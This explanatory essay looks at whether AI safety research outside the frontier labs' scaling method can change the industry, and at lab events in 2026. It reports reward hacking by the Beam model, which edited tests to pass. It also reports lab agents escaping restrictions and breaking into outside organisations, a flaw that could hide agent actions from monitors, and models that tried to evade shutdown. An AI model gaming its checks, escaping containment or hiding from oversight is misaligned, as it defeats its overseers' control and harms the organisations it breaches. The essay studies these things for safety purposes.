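# Can alternative AI methods displace the frontier labs? Safety research outside the scaling mainstream

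## What is the scaling mainstream, and how could research outside it matter?

A few companies, known as frontier labs, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The scaling mainstream is the method these labs largely share. Each trains a very large neural network on an enormous body of text, then rewards it for good answers and finished work. Each keeps adding computing power (compute) to get more capable models from the same method.

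Some researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, think the problem is the labs' method itself and not only how carefully they apply it. These researchers work on other ways to build capable AI, mostly at universities, non-profit institutes and young companies with far smaller budgets than the labs. They hope a different method might produce systems that reliably pursue what their designers and users intend, which the field calls alignment. They also hope to influence the industry, but it is less clear how a small group's work could change what much richer companies do.

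### How the labs make a frontier model

The labs publish little about their methods. In its documentation for GPT-5.5, OpenAI lists only the kinds of data it used (public internet text, material from partners, and material from users and human trainers) and adds that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is a tick-box form on which the company chose the highest option for text, more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by more than 100 independent experts, lists the lack of public information about AI development as a main gap in the evidence.

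The outline is not in doubt, though, and Reflection AI, a company outside the frontier group, has supplied much of the detail. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company made Beam, a model that anyone can download. The figures are the company's own, and a frontier lab's are presumably larger.

The work starts with pretraining. A neural network consists of simple units in layers, and the strength of each connection between units is a number, called a weight or parameter, that training can change. Engineers give the network a stretch of text and have it assign a probability to every token that might come next. The penalty for each prediction, called the loss, is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats this over trillions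 of tokens. The network learns grammar, chemistry and Python without being explicitly taught them, because they help it predict the next token.

For Beam's web data, Reflection AI started with 245 billion raw pages and removed exact duplicates, which left 97 billion documents to filter. With code and scientific text added, the final mixture held 13.7 trillion distinct tokens. Training repeated many of them, for 23.8 trillion in all, and code and English web pages each supplied about 35 per cent. The run took just under four weeks on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips. This stage produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given but does not yet reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

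Developers then train the base model on sample replies of the kind they want, and after that on human ratings. This last step is usually called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial for power engineers, describes it in three stages: people compare answers, a second network called the reward model learns from their comparisons, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In the standard formulation, the reward model gives each answer a score $r$, and training fits the scores so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. The reward model saves labour because it can grade many millions of answers, which people cannot do.

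Human judgment now often guides training indirectly. Researchers at Anthropic describe a mixture of human preference data, preferences generated by another AI model, and rewards for outcomes. Reflection AI used AI judges to grade Beam's answers against written criteria, along with reward models it had calibrated to human judgments. It wanted Beam to follow a ranked set of principles in which safety came first and no instruction could override it, while helpfulness was a lower-ranked default.

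The remaining stage trains the model by rewarding results. The model gets a task, such as fixing a bug in a large piece of software, and works through it in many steps, running commands and reading the output. An automatic check then determines whether it succeeded. For software tasks, Reflection AI required tests that fail on the unrepaired code and pass on the repaired code. The model attempts each task several times, and training makes the steps in attempts that score above the group's average more likely and the steps in below-average attempts less likely.

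Beam's main run of this kind produced over 100 million attempts at nearly a million tasks in four weeks, using about 10,500 chips. The median attempt took about 12 minutes, and about 2 per cent lasted more than an hour. About one training step in five used at least one attempt that had run for over six hours. Automatic checks sometimes accept a trick, such as an edit to the tests, as a real solution, so Reflection AI used another model to look for cheating and gave detected cheats no credit for success. The company had to revise that model's instructions during the run because Beam kept finding new tricks.

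Before release, developers add other software around the model. They give it tools, memory and access to a computer, which makes it an agent, a system that chooses actions to achieve goals. They may also add filters that block harmful inputs or outputs. A guardrail is a separate system of this kind that estimates whether a proposed output or action is harmful and can stop it.

### Why more compute has kept buying more ability

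The mainstream owes much of its hold on the industry to a statistical regularity. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues observed that a language model's loss falls as a power law in the size of the network, the amount of data and the compute spent on training. The pattern held across several orders of magnitude, as *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) recounts. Reflection AI writes the law for compute as

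$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

where $C$ is training compute, $a$ sets the scale, $b$ is a negative exponent and $c$ is a floor that no amount of compute gets below.

Under such a law, every tenfold increase in compute shrinks the reducible loss, the part above the floor, by the same proportion. If $b$ were −0.05, for example, ten times the compute would remove about 11 per cent of the reducible loss, and a thousand times the compute would remove about 29 per cent. These returns are poor by most standards but predictable, so a company can commit a large sum to a training run knowing roughly what loss it will get. Reflection AI trained a series of smaller models, from about 300 million active parameters upwards, fitted the curve to them, and reports that the full-sized Beam matched the prediction.

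Kaplan's group recommended putting most of any increase in compute into bigger networks, but later researchers found that network size and the amount of data should grow at an equal pace. The case for using more compute still held after this correction. The scaling curve forecasts a model's loss, which measures how well it guesses the next token. A lower loss does not necessarily mean a new ability, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that particular capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably.

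Reflection AI also used its ladder to decide which new ideas to accept, a practice that directly affects researchers outside the mainstream. For each proposed change, the company calculated compute efficiency, which is the compute the old recipe would need to reach a given loss divided by the compute the new recipe used. It accepted a change to the pretraining recipe only if the change reliably raised this ratio at several model sizes (it treated shifts under 5 per cent as noise) and did no harm elsewhere. A change that made models safer but needed 10 per cent more compute to reach the same loss would score about 0.91 and, on that rule alone, be rejected.

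Safety researchers use the term *alignment tax* for the extra expense, delay or lost ability that comes with building a system the safer way. The essay *Reshaping the AI Industry* presents the problem as a thought experiment in which someone finds a trick that solves alignment robustly but adds 10 per cent to the compute for training any model. It asks whether AI developers everywhere would adopt the trick, ignore it, or follow a third course in which the industry's leaders promise to use it once their models become dangerous and then misjudge when that happens.

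There is less evidence on how the reward-driven stage scales. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* finds few earlier works on the subject. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that the first part of a run can predict the rest, but that different methods level off at different levels of performance. It also reports that the field has no standard recipe like the one for pretraining.

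Developers have increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning anyway. According to the same paper, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model from the start of 2025, took 3.75 per cent as much compute as its pretraining. Beam's took about 1.7 times as much chip-time as its pretraining, if both sets of chips ran throughout. Chip-time is a rough measure and the models come from different companies, but the change in proportion is too large for those differences to explain.

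Reflection AI says Beam's scores kept rising with "no sign of a plateau". Some of the gain also carried over to tasks Beam was not being trained on. Its score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 over a stretch of training that contained no search tasks.

More compute also helps when a model is in use. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and within limits it does better on hard problems when it is allowed to write more of them. A lab can therefore spend money in three places, and so far all three have improved results. But the scaling curves are fitted to past runs, so they don't show where the trend will stop.

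### What counts as a different paradigm

Much of the safety objection concerns training that rewards results. A system rewarded for the outcome of hours of independent work learns whatever habits earn the reward. Its developers choose the final check, but not the aims the system forms while learning to pass it. Beam's tricks are a mild example, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that it has become more common for models to tell tests from real use and to find loopholes in evaluations. The mainstream response is to improve the checks. Researchers who doubt that this will be enough for much more capable systems want to change what the systems learn from.

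An alternative paradigm is a way of building capable AI that differs from the mainstream in what engineers train or in what the training rewards. Adding chips or improving tuning does not make a new paradigm. The definition is still loose, because every method in the field descends from another. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, presents this ancestry as a family tree: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022, and long written-out reasoning in 2024. It is therefore useful to ask how far back a proposal's last common ancestor with today's chatbots lies. The computer scientist Yann LeCun would branch off after deep learning and before the transformer-based language model. Gary Marcus, a cognitive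 scientist and longtime critic of the mainstream, would combine deep learning with something else.

In the spring of 2025, Abram Demski, a safety researcher who works on the mathematical theory of agents, proposed a ladder that measures the same thing from the builder's side. The bottom rung is small changes to current generative AI. Above that is scaling up an existing theory. His example was infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical account of how an agent should learn and decide when none of its hypotheses describes the world exactly. A large working system built on that theory would be entirely new. The top rung is starting from nothing, which means inventing a new theory before building anything. Demski wanted people on every rung, in proportions that depend partly on how much time remains before AI becomes very powerful.

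This ladder belonged to the first of two priorities, developing a safer technology that the labs could switch to. The other was to make AI less of an agent, under the current paradigm or a new one. Demski would stop rewarding models directly across long chains of activity and look for other ways to get similar benefits. One speculative example he gave was networks close to today's that work more like *model-based* reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a model of the world and plans with it. He expected this to be easier to inspect than current practice, which reinforces whole chains of reasoning based on their results.

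He would also drop the chatbot's persona. He drew a comparison with robot arms that help disabled people eat. An arm mounted across the table spoon-feeds the patient, while an arm fitted as a prosthesis lets patients feed themselves. The software equivalent of the prosthesis is a very good autocomplete, which helps people write down their own thoughts faster but doesn't write the essay for them.

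Specialists can disagree about which rung a proposal belongs on. One researcher replied to Demski that any infra-Bayesian system able to compete with language models would in practice look like a modest change to the fine-tuning stage, which would put it near the bottom of the ladder. Demski thought this showed a lack of imagination. A proposal on a low rung can still be an alternative paradigm. For example, ending rewards over long tasks would change what the training rewards, even though it would leave the transformer and its trillions of tokens unchanged.

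### Six ways outside work could matter

A *theory of change* is the chain of steps by which a piece of work is supposed to lead to its intended outcome. Theories of change for research outside the mainstream aim at different outcomes. In displacement, an alternative paradigm replaces the mainstream one as the way the most capable AI is built, whoever builds it. In adoption, the frontier labs take up an outside method, in whole or as a component. The two can overlap, as when a frontier lab rebuilds its flagship model on an outside method.

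The boldest plan is to outcompete the labs. A small group would find a method that is safer and also gets more ability from each unit of compute or data. Early results would bring in money to scale the method up, the group's systems would beat the labs' own, and the rest of the industry would follow or lose its customers. Founders of some *neolabs* hold versions of this view. The press uses this term for new research-first companies that are started by well-known scientists and funded by investors before they have a product. LeCun left Meta to found one. Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, co-founded another, Safe Superintelligence, whose only planned product is a safe superintelligence.

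Demski's own plan would leave the labs in place and give them an alternative to switch to. Outside researchers would start from published demonstrations of current models misbehaving and build a system that does better on several of the same measures, without tuning it to them. They would then develop it until a lab could use it. If a lab later saw warning signs in its own models, it would switch, because doing so would be a much smaller sacrifice than giving up its product. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* also describes labs turning to ready proposals, but for a different reason. It argues that no lab will risk a new paradigm while scaling still works, and that if scaling stalls, the labs will spend a few months trying whatever proposals they already have.

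Some researchers outside the mainstream would settle for supplying a component of the labs' systems. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, leads LawZero, a non-profit developing a system called Scientist AI, which would predict and explain without pursuing goals of its own. In its nearest-term use, it would serve as a guardrail for a lab's agent, estimating the probability that a proposed action will do harm and blocking the action if that probability is above some threshold. The labs already run filters, so they have a place for such a component. For the approach to succeed, the outside version must work better than the labs' own filters, a lab must install it, and it must keep working as the agents it checks grow more capable.

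Outside research could also change the labs through regulation. If outsiders demonstrated a system that was useful and measurably safer, officials would learn that such safety is achievable, the labs could no longer deny it, and officials would require it by law. The labs would then comply even where the rule was a burden, because their competitors would face the same one. This argument has no single author. Its clearest statements came from people defending Demski's plan against the objection that nobody can steer an industry away from its most competitive technology. They answered that governments routinely impose burdensome safety rules, and that societies gave up leaded petrol, asbestos and CFCs once the harm was well known. For regulation to work this way, officials would need to believe that the risk is real and that the substitute helps, and the substitute would have to be available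 in time.

*Preparing for a warning shot* quotes an early 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He wrote that much more significant action might one day be warranted, but only given "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". *Preparing for a warning shot* also reports that some people already consider the signs of misalignment published by the labs to be exaggerated. This is also a problem for Demski's plan, which depends on a lab recognising a warning when it comes.

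Other researchers prepare for whatever comes after today's models. Steven Byrnes, for example, studies how to make AI safe if it learns somewhat like a human brain. Such work could matter even if outsiders don't cause the change of paradigm themselves. The mainstream might reach its limits, or someone might find a better method for commercial reasons. If the new systems differed so much from language models that existing safety techniques no longer fit, the labs, in a hurry, could use techniques that had been worked out in advance. The computer scientist Boaz Barak starts from the opposite assumption in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), that future systems will be, to a significant extent, scaled-up versions of current ones. He therefore doubts that safety approaches that show no sign of working on today's models will succeed later.

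The last plan requires the least from researchers outside the mainstream. Vladimir_Nesov (2025) described it in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a post that grew from his reply to Demski. Human researchers would develop an unusual line of work part of the way and write it down. Once AI systems could do research themselves, the people who still controlled them would direct them to finish it, which they would do far faster than people could. Nesov argues that even hopelessly incomplete agendas are useful, because without them people would have to leave more of the choice of direction to the AI's judgment. Demski answered that work meant to change events during the critical years has to produce a safer technology that is almost ready to use, and that ideas an AI might elaborate are a long way from that.

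| Route | What must be true | Link most in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Outcompete the labs | The safer method also yields more ability for the money, and its inventors can pay for scaling it up | Taking and keeping a lead with far less compute, when the labs can copy what works |
| Have a replacement ready | The method is close to frontier quality before the labs need it | A lab reads the warning signs as a reason to switch |
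| Supply a component | The part works with other people's models, at a cost the labs will bear | The guardrail stays reliable as the agents it checks become more capable |
| Show regulators a safer option | A demonstration persuades officials, who can write and enforce a rule for all competitors | Governments act before the evidence of danger is overwhelming |
| Prepare for a successor | A different kind of system replaces today's models, and researchers have guessed its kind correctly | The successor differs enough; *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* assumes that it largely will not |
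| Leave ideas for AI researchers | AI systems can finish the work, and people still choose what they work on | A partial idea adds much to what those systems would have devised unaided |

Only the first route needs a small group to beat the labs. In the other five, someone else supplies the scale, usually the labs or AI systems doing research. The routes also differ greatly in what the outsiders must produce. A replacement has to come close enough to the frontier that the alignment tax is acceptable. A guardrail can be much worse than the agent at writing software, as long as it is good at recognising harm. An agenda meant for AI systems to finish doesn't require the outsiders to build a working system.

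## Why not try to influence the frontier labs directly?

Most of those routes end with a frontier lab acting on somebody else's work. A safety researcher could influence a lab more directly by working there. Others put pressure on the labs from outside, as auditors, journalists or critics. Researchers who build something different instead have several reasons for doing neither. Each reason has a serious counterargument, and the events of 2026 tested both the reasons and the counterarguments.

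### Speeding up what they fear

Frontier labs mainly produce research that makes AI more capable. Critics of working at the labs think this research is harmful in itself while nobody knows how to align systems smarter than people, and they doubt that a new employee can avoid contributing to it by working only on safety. Much safety research also improves the labs' models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback helped make chatbots good enough to sell. Engineers can use tests for dangerous abilities as targets when they train the next model. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, could help them make the network more efficient.

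The usual defence of joining a lab is that one person hardly affects its pace, because the lab would otherwise hire someone almost as good. Critics point out that this assumes the recruit is easy to replace when the work adds capability but hard to replace when it adds safety. Both could be true if many good engineers apply to the lab but few applicants care about alignment. Defenders add that if a lab can solve alignment, helping it do so would do far more good than a slight speed-up would do harm. They admit that some probabilities would reverse this conclusion, but they consider those probabilities unrealistic. Much of the dispute about speed therefore comes from disagreement about whether alignment can be solved at a lab.

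AI systems now do enough of the work at frontier labs to affect the case for joining one. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026. WPXI reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that METR estimated the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the increase to help from AI. An additional engineer therefore probably affects that pace less than before, and an additional safety researcher may matter less too if AI takes over safety research at the same rate. Researchers who stay outside the labs may still contribute to their progress, because the labs can use any published method that beats the mainstream.

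### What a company wants from safety research

A company that earns its money by releasing models has reason to prefer safety research that lets the releases continue. This preference can affect the research without anyone telling a scientist to change a result, because managers decide which projects get staff and compute. A project that may end in advice to stop releasing models starts at a disadvantage.

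In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines how a lab might arrive at its official view of AI risk. A chief executive who wants to win the race to advanced AI consults two respected safety thinkers. One believes that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with racing. The other's views, if read loosely, could justify racing in some circumstances. The executive adopts the second thinker's model, and the version that spreads through the company is more favourable to racing than anything the thinker proposed. This happens whether the executive is cynical or is sincerely worried but bad at noticing rationalisations.

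Critics also doubt that one conscientious employee can do much. Would-be whistleblowers need enough seniority to see the evidence, and they will probably get only one chance, because the company can move a known whistleblower away from sensitive work. They also have to pick a moment when the danger will be obvious to outsiders. A confidentiality agreement may stop employees who discover something useful about alignment from taking it elsewhere.

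Defenders of lab work consider this too cynical. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a public statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so an employee who raises the subject at work can cite the statement. Defenders also call the cynicism selective. Critics suspect lab researchers of believing in ordinary deep learning because that belief lets them take enjoyable, well-paid jobs without guilt. Defenders reply that believing only theory can help is convenient too, because it lets people avoid the fierce competition of mainstream machine learning and do pleasant research at a non-profit.

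This seems right about motives, since suspicion of either group's motives is poor evidence about whether its methods work. But the argument about incentives doesn't depend only on motives, because a theorist at a non-profit has no product launch that a bad result would delay.

### Searching under the streetlight

The theorist does have funders, and Wentworth thinks that how funders and colleagues reward work has distorted the whole field, inside and outside the labs. He compares most safety researchers to the drunk in the old joke who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. He believes they work on easy problems rather than the ones likely to decide whether humanity survives. In the postmortem, he largely takes this for granted and tries to explain how it came about.

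Part of his explanation is a selection effect, which he illustrates with two new graduates, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people's other sources of information are misleading. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to policy work. Bob spends the same months on *debate*, a proposal in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. He produces some small but tangible results, so he continues and his funders keep paying, though nobody can easily tell whether his work makes human survival more likely. As this happens with more researchers, most of the field ends up working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

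The other part concerns how an individual researcher thinks. Carol is also studying latent knowledge, and she notices that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. Some failures would then be undetectable, so nobody could fix them by trial and error. She wonders for a few seconds whether a method could work without trustworthy sensors, sees nowhere to begin, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she may justify this by saying that the simpler version is useful progress, or that near-term AI systems will solve the hard version. Wentworth thinks arguing with these reasons is pointless because she will find another.

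He blames the field's reliance on university effective altruism clubs, which mostly bring in ordinary science and engineering undergraduates. His remedy is to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, who in his experience can find ways to start on problems that leave others stuck. He would also keep them in a community largely separate from the existing field, so that their colleagues reward progress on the hard problems.

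Wentworth concedes that his selection model would hold even if the easy problems were the right ones. This is a large concession, because tangible results are also how researchers find out that they are wrong. A physicist who sees a foothold in a problem that gives no feedback could be mistaken for years. The field's opinion of its own mistakes is also inconclusive. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The errors they commonly named included relying too much on theoretical argument, which counts against Wentworth's remedy, but also supporting the leading AI companies and thinking too little independently. The sample was small and included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a historically influential group that many of the interviewees criticised.

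The postmortem gives a narrower reason to avoid the labs than it first appears to. A non-profit that runs small debate experiments is choosing tractable work over the hard problems just as much as a lab that runs them. Wentworth's argument favours working outside the labs for someone who already has some grasp of a hard problem and would lose the time or the nerve to pursue it at a company that measures progress by the next model.

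### If the labs are wrong together

The labs' safety methods share assumptions. One is Barak's premise that future systems will largely resemble today's. Another is that developers will see problems early enough to fix them. If either is false, many methods could fail at once, however many teams are working on them.

Researchers read a reasoning model's written steps to catch it planning something it shouldn't. This safeguard, which the labs share, was already weakening in 2026. Two OpenAI researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, were lead authors on an influential paper about this kind of monitoring, according to a comment that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Korbak had spent months warning colleagues that they were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. In September, *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott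 and Hendrycks, 2026) described concerns that OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor for misaligned behaviour. Balesni wanted the whole industry to avoid "neuralese", in which a model reasons in its internal numbers and not in words. If every lab adopted it, they would all lose this safeguard.

AE Studio, a software company with its own alignment research team, takes what it calls the "neglected approaches" approach to this kind of uncertainty. Nobody knows which line of research will solve alignment, and the well-known agendas probably cover only a small part of the plausible ones. The company favours trying many neglected ideas in parallel, including ones that will probably fail, because a single success could matter a great deal. The argument is strongest if the neglected ideas would fail for different reasons from the popular ones.

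But an idea can be neglected because competent people looked at it and moved on. Some defenders of lab work say this about provably safe AI, which aims for mathematical guarantees about a system's behaviour. It would need a whole new way of building AI, which they expect not to work. They also think its main attraction is dangerous if designers can't write down the right goal, because the system would reliably pursue exactly what they wrote. They think current language models are a better starting point because these models understand ordinary language and tend to interpret goals in a short-sighted, sensible way.

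The assumption the labs share could also be true. Seven of McLean's interviewees expected the first human-level AI to be roughly an improved version of the language models of the time, while four leaned towards something quite different. Two of the seven would concentrate on language models however likely that outcome is, because researchers can study them now and can't study a system that nobody has invented. McLean compares this to watching the truck heading towards you, even if heart disease is more likely to kill you.

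### What a job at a lab offers

The truck argument favours lab researchers, who can study the most capable models during training and before release, and who have the compute to run large experiments. Their employer can also put a method that works straight into its next model. Human feedback and Anthropic's constitutional AI, in which a model learns partly from an AI's judgments based on written principles, both reached users this way. An outsider with an equally good method must first persuade a lab to try it.

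Outsiders' access to the labs' models improved during 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR obtained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' raw written reasoning. Such access is much more useful for measuring what a lab has built than for training a different kind of system, which would also require a lab's compute.

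### What insiders won in 2026

In July, lab employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to pace AI development. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was one of 1,386 signatories, who make up 8 to 10 per cent of all frontier lab staff, according to a rough guess in thezvi's account. Even if the guess is well off, a company would find it hard to replace that many people.

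Then, on 9 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. Safety researchers had left labs with public warnings before. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) describes departures from both OpenAI and Anthropic within one week in February. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this time, key people still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Public attention surged, and within days the heads of frontier labs were calling for a slowdown.

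On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. It is hard to say how much of this the staff achieved, because the labs' agents had been breaking into other organisations' computers over the summer, which would have put pressure on the companies even if no employee had spoken up.

The clearest success for insiders came on 28 September, when OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns that OpenAI's researchers raised. An outside theorist could hardly have done the same, since the model was not yet public.

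OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

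Anthropic began to carry out its pledge on evaluators within about a month. It gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR may publish its findings without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data and some details of model design. Anthropic had also signed up the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such evaluation over five years. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there were still no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

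On 30 November Anthropic went further and put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Its head, Amodei, said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough. He called six weeks a substantial delay because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

UA.News reported in *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) that dozens of engineers had already moved from capability work to safety, security and related teams, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller-scale internal research continued. Anthropic had been a listed company for less than two weeks, and its shares rose 15.9 per cent that day. One day's trading proves little, but the rise is some evidence against the view that investors always punish caution.

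### What they failed to prevent

Anthropic once promised to halt development if it could not control the risks of its models, but it removed that pledge in February. The November delay does not restore the pledge, because the company chose the length of the delay and can end it at any time. Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but the company would make that judgment itself.

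Safety staff also failed to prevent a series of break-ins by the labs' own models. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to get into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic's Claude hacked three organisations, Google's Gemini hacked three companies, and Meta's Muse hacked another. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

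The way these cases came to light gives mixed evidence of how well the labs' internal checks work. Anthropic found its three by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. But Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, and Google disclosed its cases only after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*.

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang. Wang had signed the July letter. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Balesni said the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak said he was dismissed over the way he communicated with METR, which was his job, and that nobody gave him details or put anything in writing.

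OpenAI said it fired the three for mishandling sensitive information, and it denied that raising safety concerns played any part. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes the company on a "significant breach of trust". The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Either way, a few people had been central to several of the year's safety gains, and their employer could remove them all in one afternoon. Wang thought the message to the remaining staff was that they could be next.

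Outside scrutiny of OpenAI continued after the firings. The company said it remained committed to third-party evaluators. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

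The labs also try to shape the laws that would bind them. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin criticises a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated privately. Under the draft, the federal government could halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary took a detailed case to one court in Washington and proved an imminent risk. Each order would lapse after 45 days. States would lose the power to require safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports from AI companies.

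Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about the states after a public outcry, but when Wiblin made his criticism, it had not offered to let the states halt training. Wiblin still thinks pressure on the labs has worked remarkably well given how little effort has gone into it. He argues that many employees want to do the right thing and that the companies fear losing them.

In 2026 the labs changed when they train, how they contain their models and who may inspect them, but none of the changes they announced replaced the basic training method. OpenAI put stronger barriers around its training and started again, and Anthropic moved staff into safety work ahead of a later start. These changes were real progress for researchers who worry mainly about haste and weak supervision, and they gave those who object to the training method some time.

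### Who should work where

Working inside a frontier lab seems to make the most sense for people whose research needs the newest models, such as those who work on monitoring, interpretability or tests for misbehaviour. This assumes that dangerous systems will closely resemble today's, so a technique that works on this year's model will probably help with the next. It also assumes that the company will act on bad news. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that a lab sometimes will, but the firings cast doubt on how reliably. A junior engineer is unlikely to change a lab's direction alone, although the July letter gave junior staff a way to act together.

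Working outside the labs looks better for people who want to change what AI systems learn from, especially if they believe that rewarding results creates unwanted goals. At a lab they would be asking their employer to give up the method behind its products, and the 2026 record contains no evidence that employees can win that argument. Working outside also looks better for theorists whose work may take years to show a result, and for anyone who expects trial and error to stop working once systems can hide their failures. All of them lose access to the best models, which matters less if they think those models are the wrong thing to study.

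People who distrust the labs' methods but doubt that the theorists will succeed can work for an evaluator. They would see a lab's models without depending on the lab for their salary, and could publish what they found. There were few such places in 2026. Evaluators also judge the labs' systems rather than build their own, so somebody else would still have to build the alternative.

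## How would Bengio's Scientist AI work, and what has been shown?

Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, is trying to build Scientist AI, a system that would estimate how likely statements are to be true. Its training would give it no reason to prefer one future over another. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and argues mathematically that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous version of it. The argument is precise, but it depends on assumptions that LawZero has yet to test on a working system.

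### Goals that nobody specified

Bengio and colleagues begin their proposal by arguing that mainstream training can produce *implicit agency*, meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified and may be unable to detect in what the system writes. The people who wrote the pretraining text often wanted to persuade someone or get something, and a network that becomes very good at continuing their text may pick up their drives along with the facts. Training by reward also teaches the model to choose outputs for the effect they will have. For example, if raters prefer answers that flatter them, the model learns to flatter.

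Problems more serious than flattery could arise because many goals share the same useful intermediate steps, such as staying switched on or gaining resources. A capable system could learn those steps whatever its goal. When Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025, TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* noted that models had misled people and tried to evade shutdown almost exclusively in contrived experiments. The break-ins of 2026 weaken that caveat because they hit real organisations, but they don't show how much of the behaviour came from imitation and how much from reward, both of which the proposal would remove.

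*The Scientist AI*, an earlier overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), divides agency into the actions open to a system, its preferences about outcomes, and its intelligence. A chess engine has preferences, since it favours winning over losing, but it can only move pieces. LawZero wants a highly intelligent system with few available actions and as little preference as possible. Such a system could forecast what a liar will say next, or what will happen if someone believes the lie, without choosing its words to bring about any outcome.

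### Separating claims from facts

The first step is *contextualization*. Software would turn raw text into statements that are either true or false, and mark each as a factual observation or a communication act. Measurements, the output of executed code and proven theorems would count as factual. Nearly everything else would be recorded as something somebody said, with the source and date. For example, "Hello!" is neither true nor false, so the software would record "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'", which can be true.

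Fornasiere and colleagues ask what would happen if people flooded the internet with text saying that the Earth is flat. A language model trained on this text would tend to repeat the claim, and each additional copy would make the fault harder to fix. After contextualization, each copy would be evidence only about the people who write such things.

Whether the Earth is flat then becomes a *latent variable*, which the system never observes directly and must infer from what it would explain. Suppose chemists in many countries report that a compound has a certain property. "The compound has this property" explains all the reports at once, while a model that represents only who said what needs a separate explanation for each. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favour the shared explanation because it is more compact. They list this as an assumption and propose checking it by asking a trained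 system the same question both as a fact and as something a person might say.

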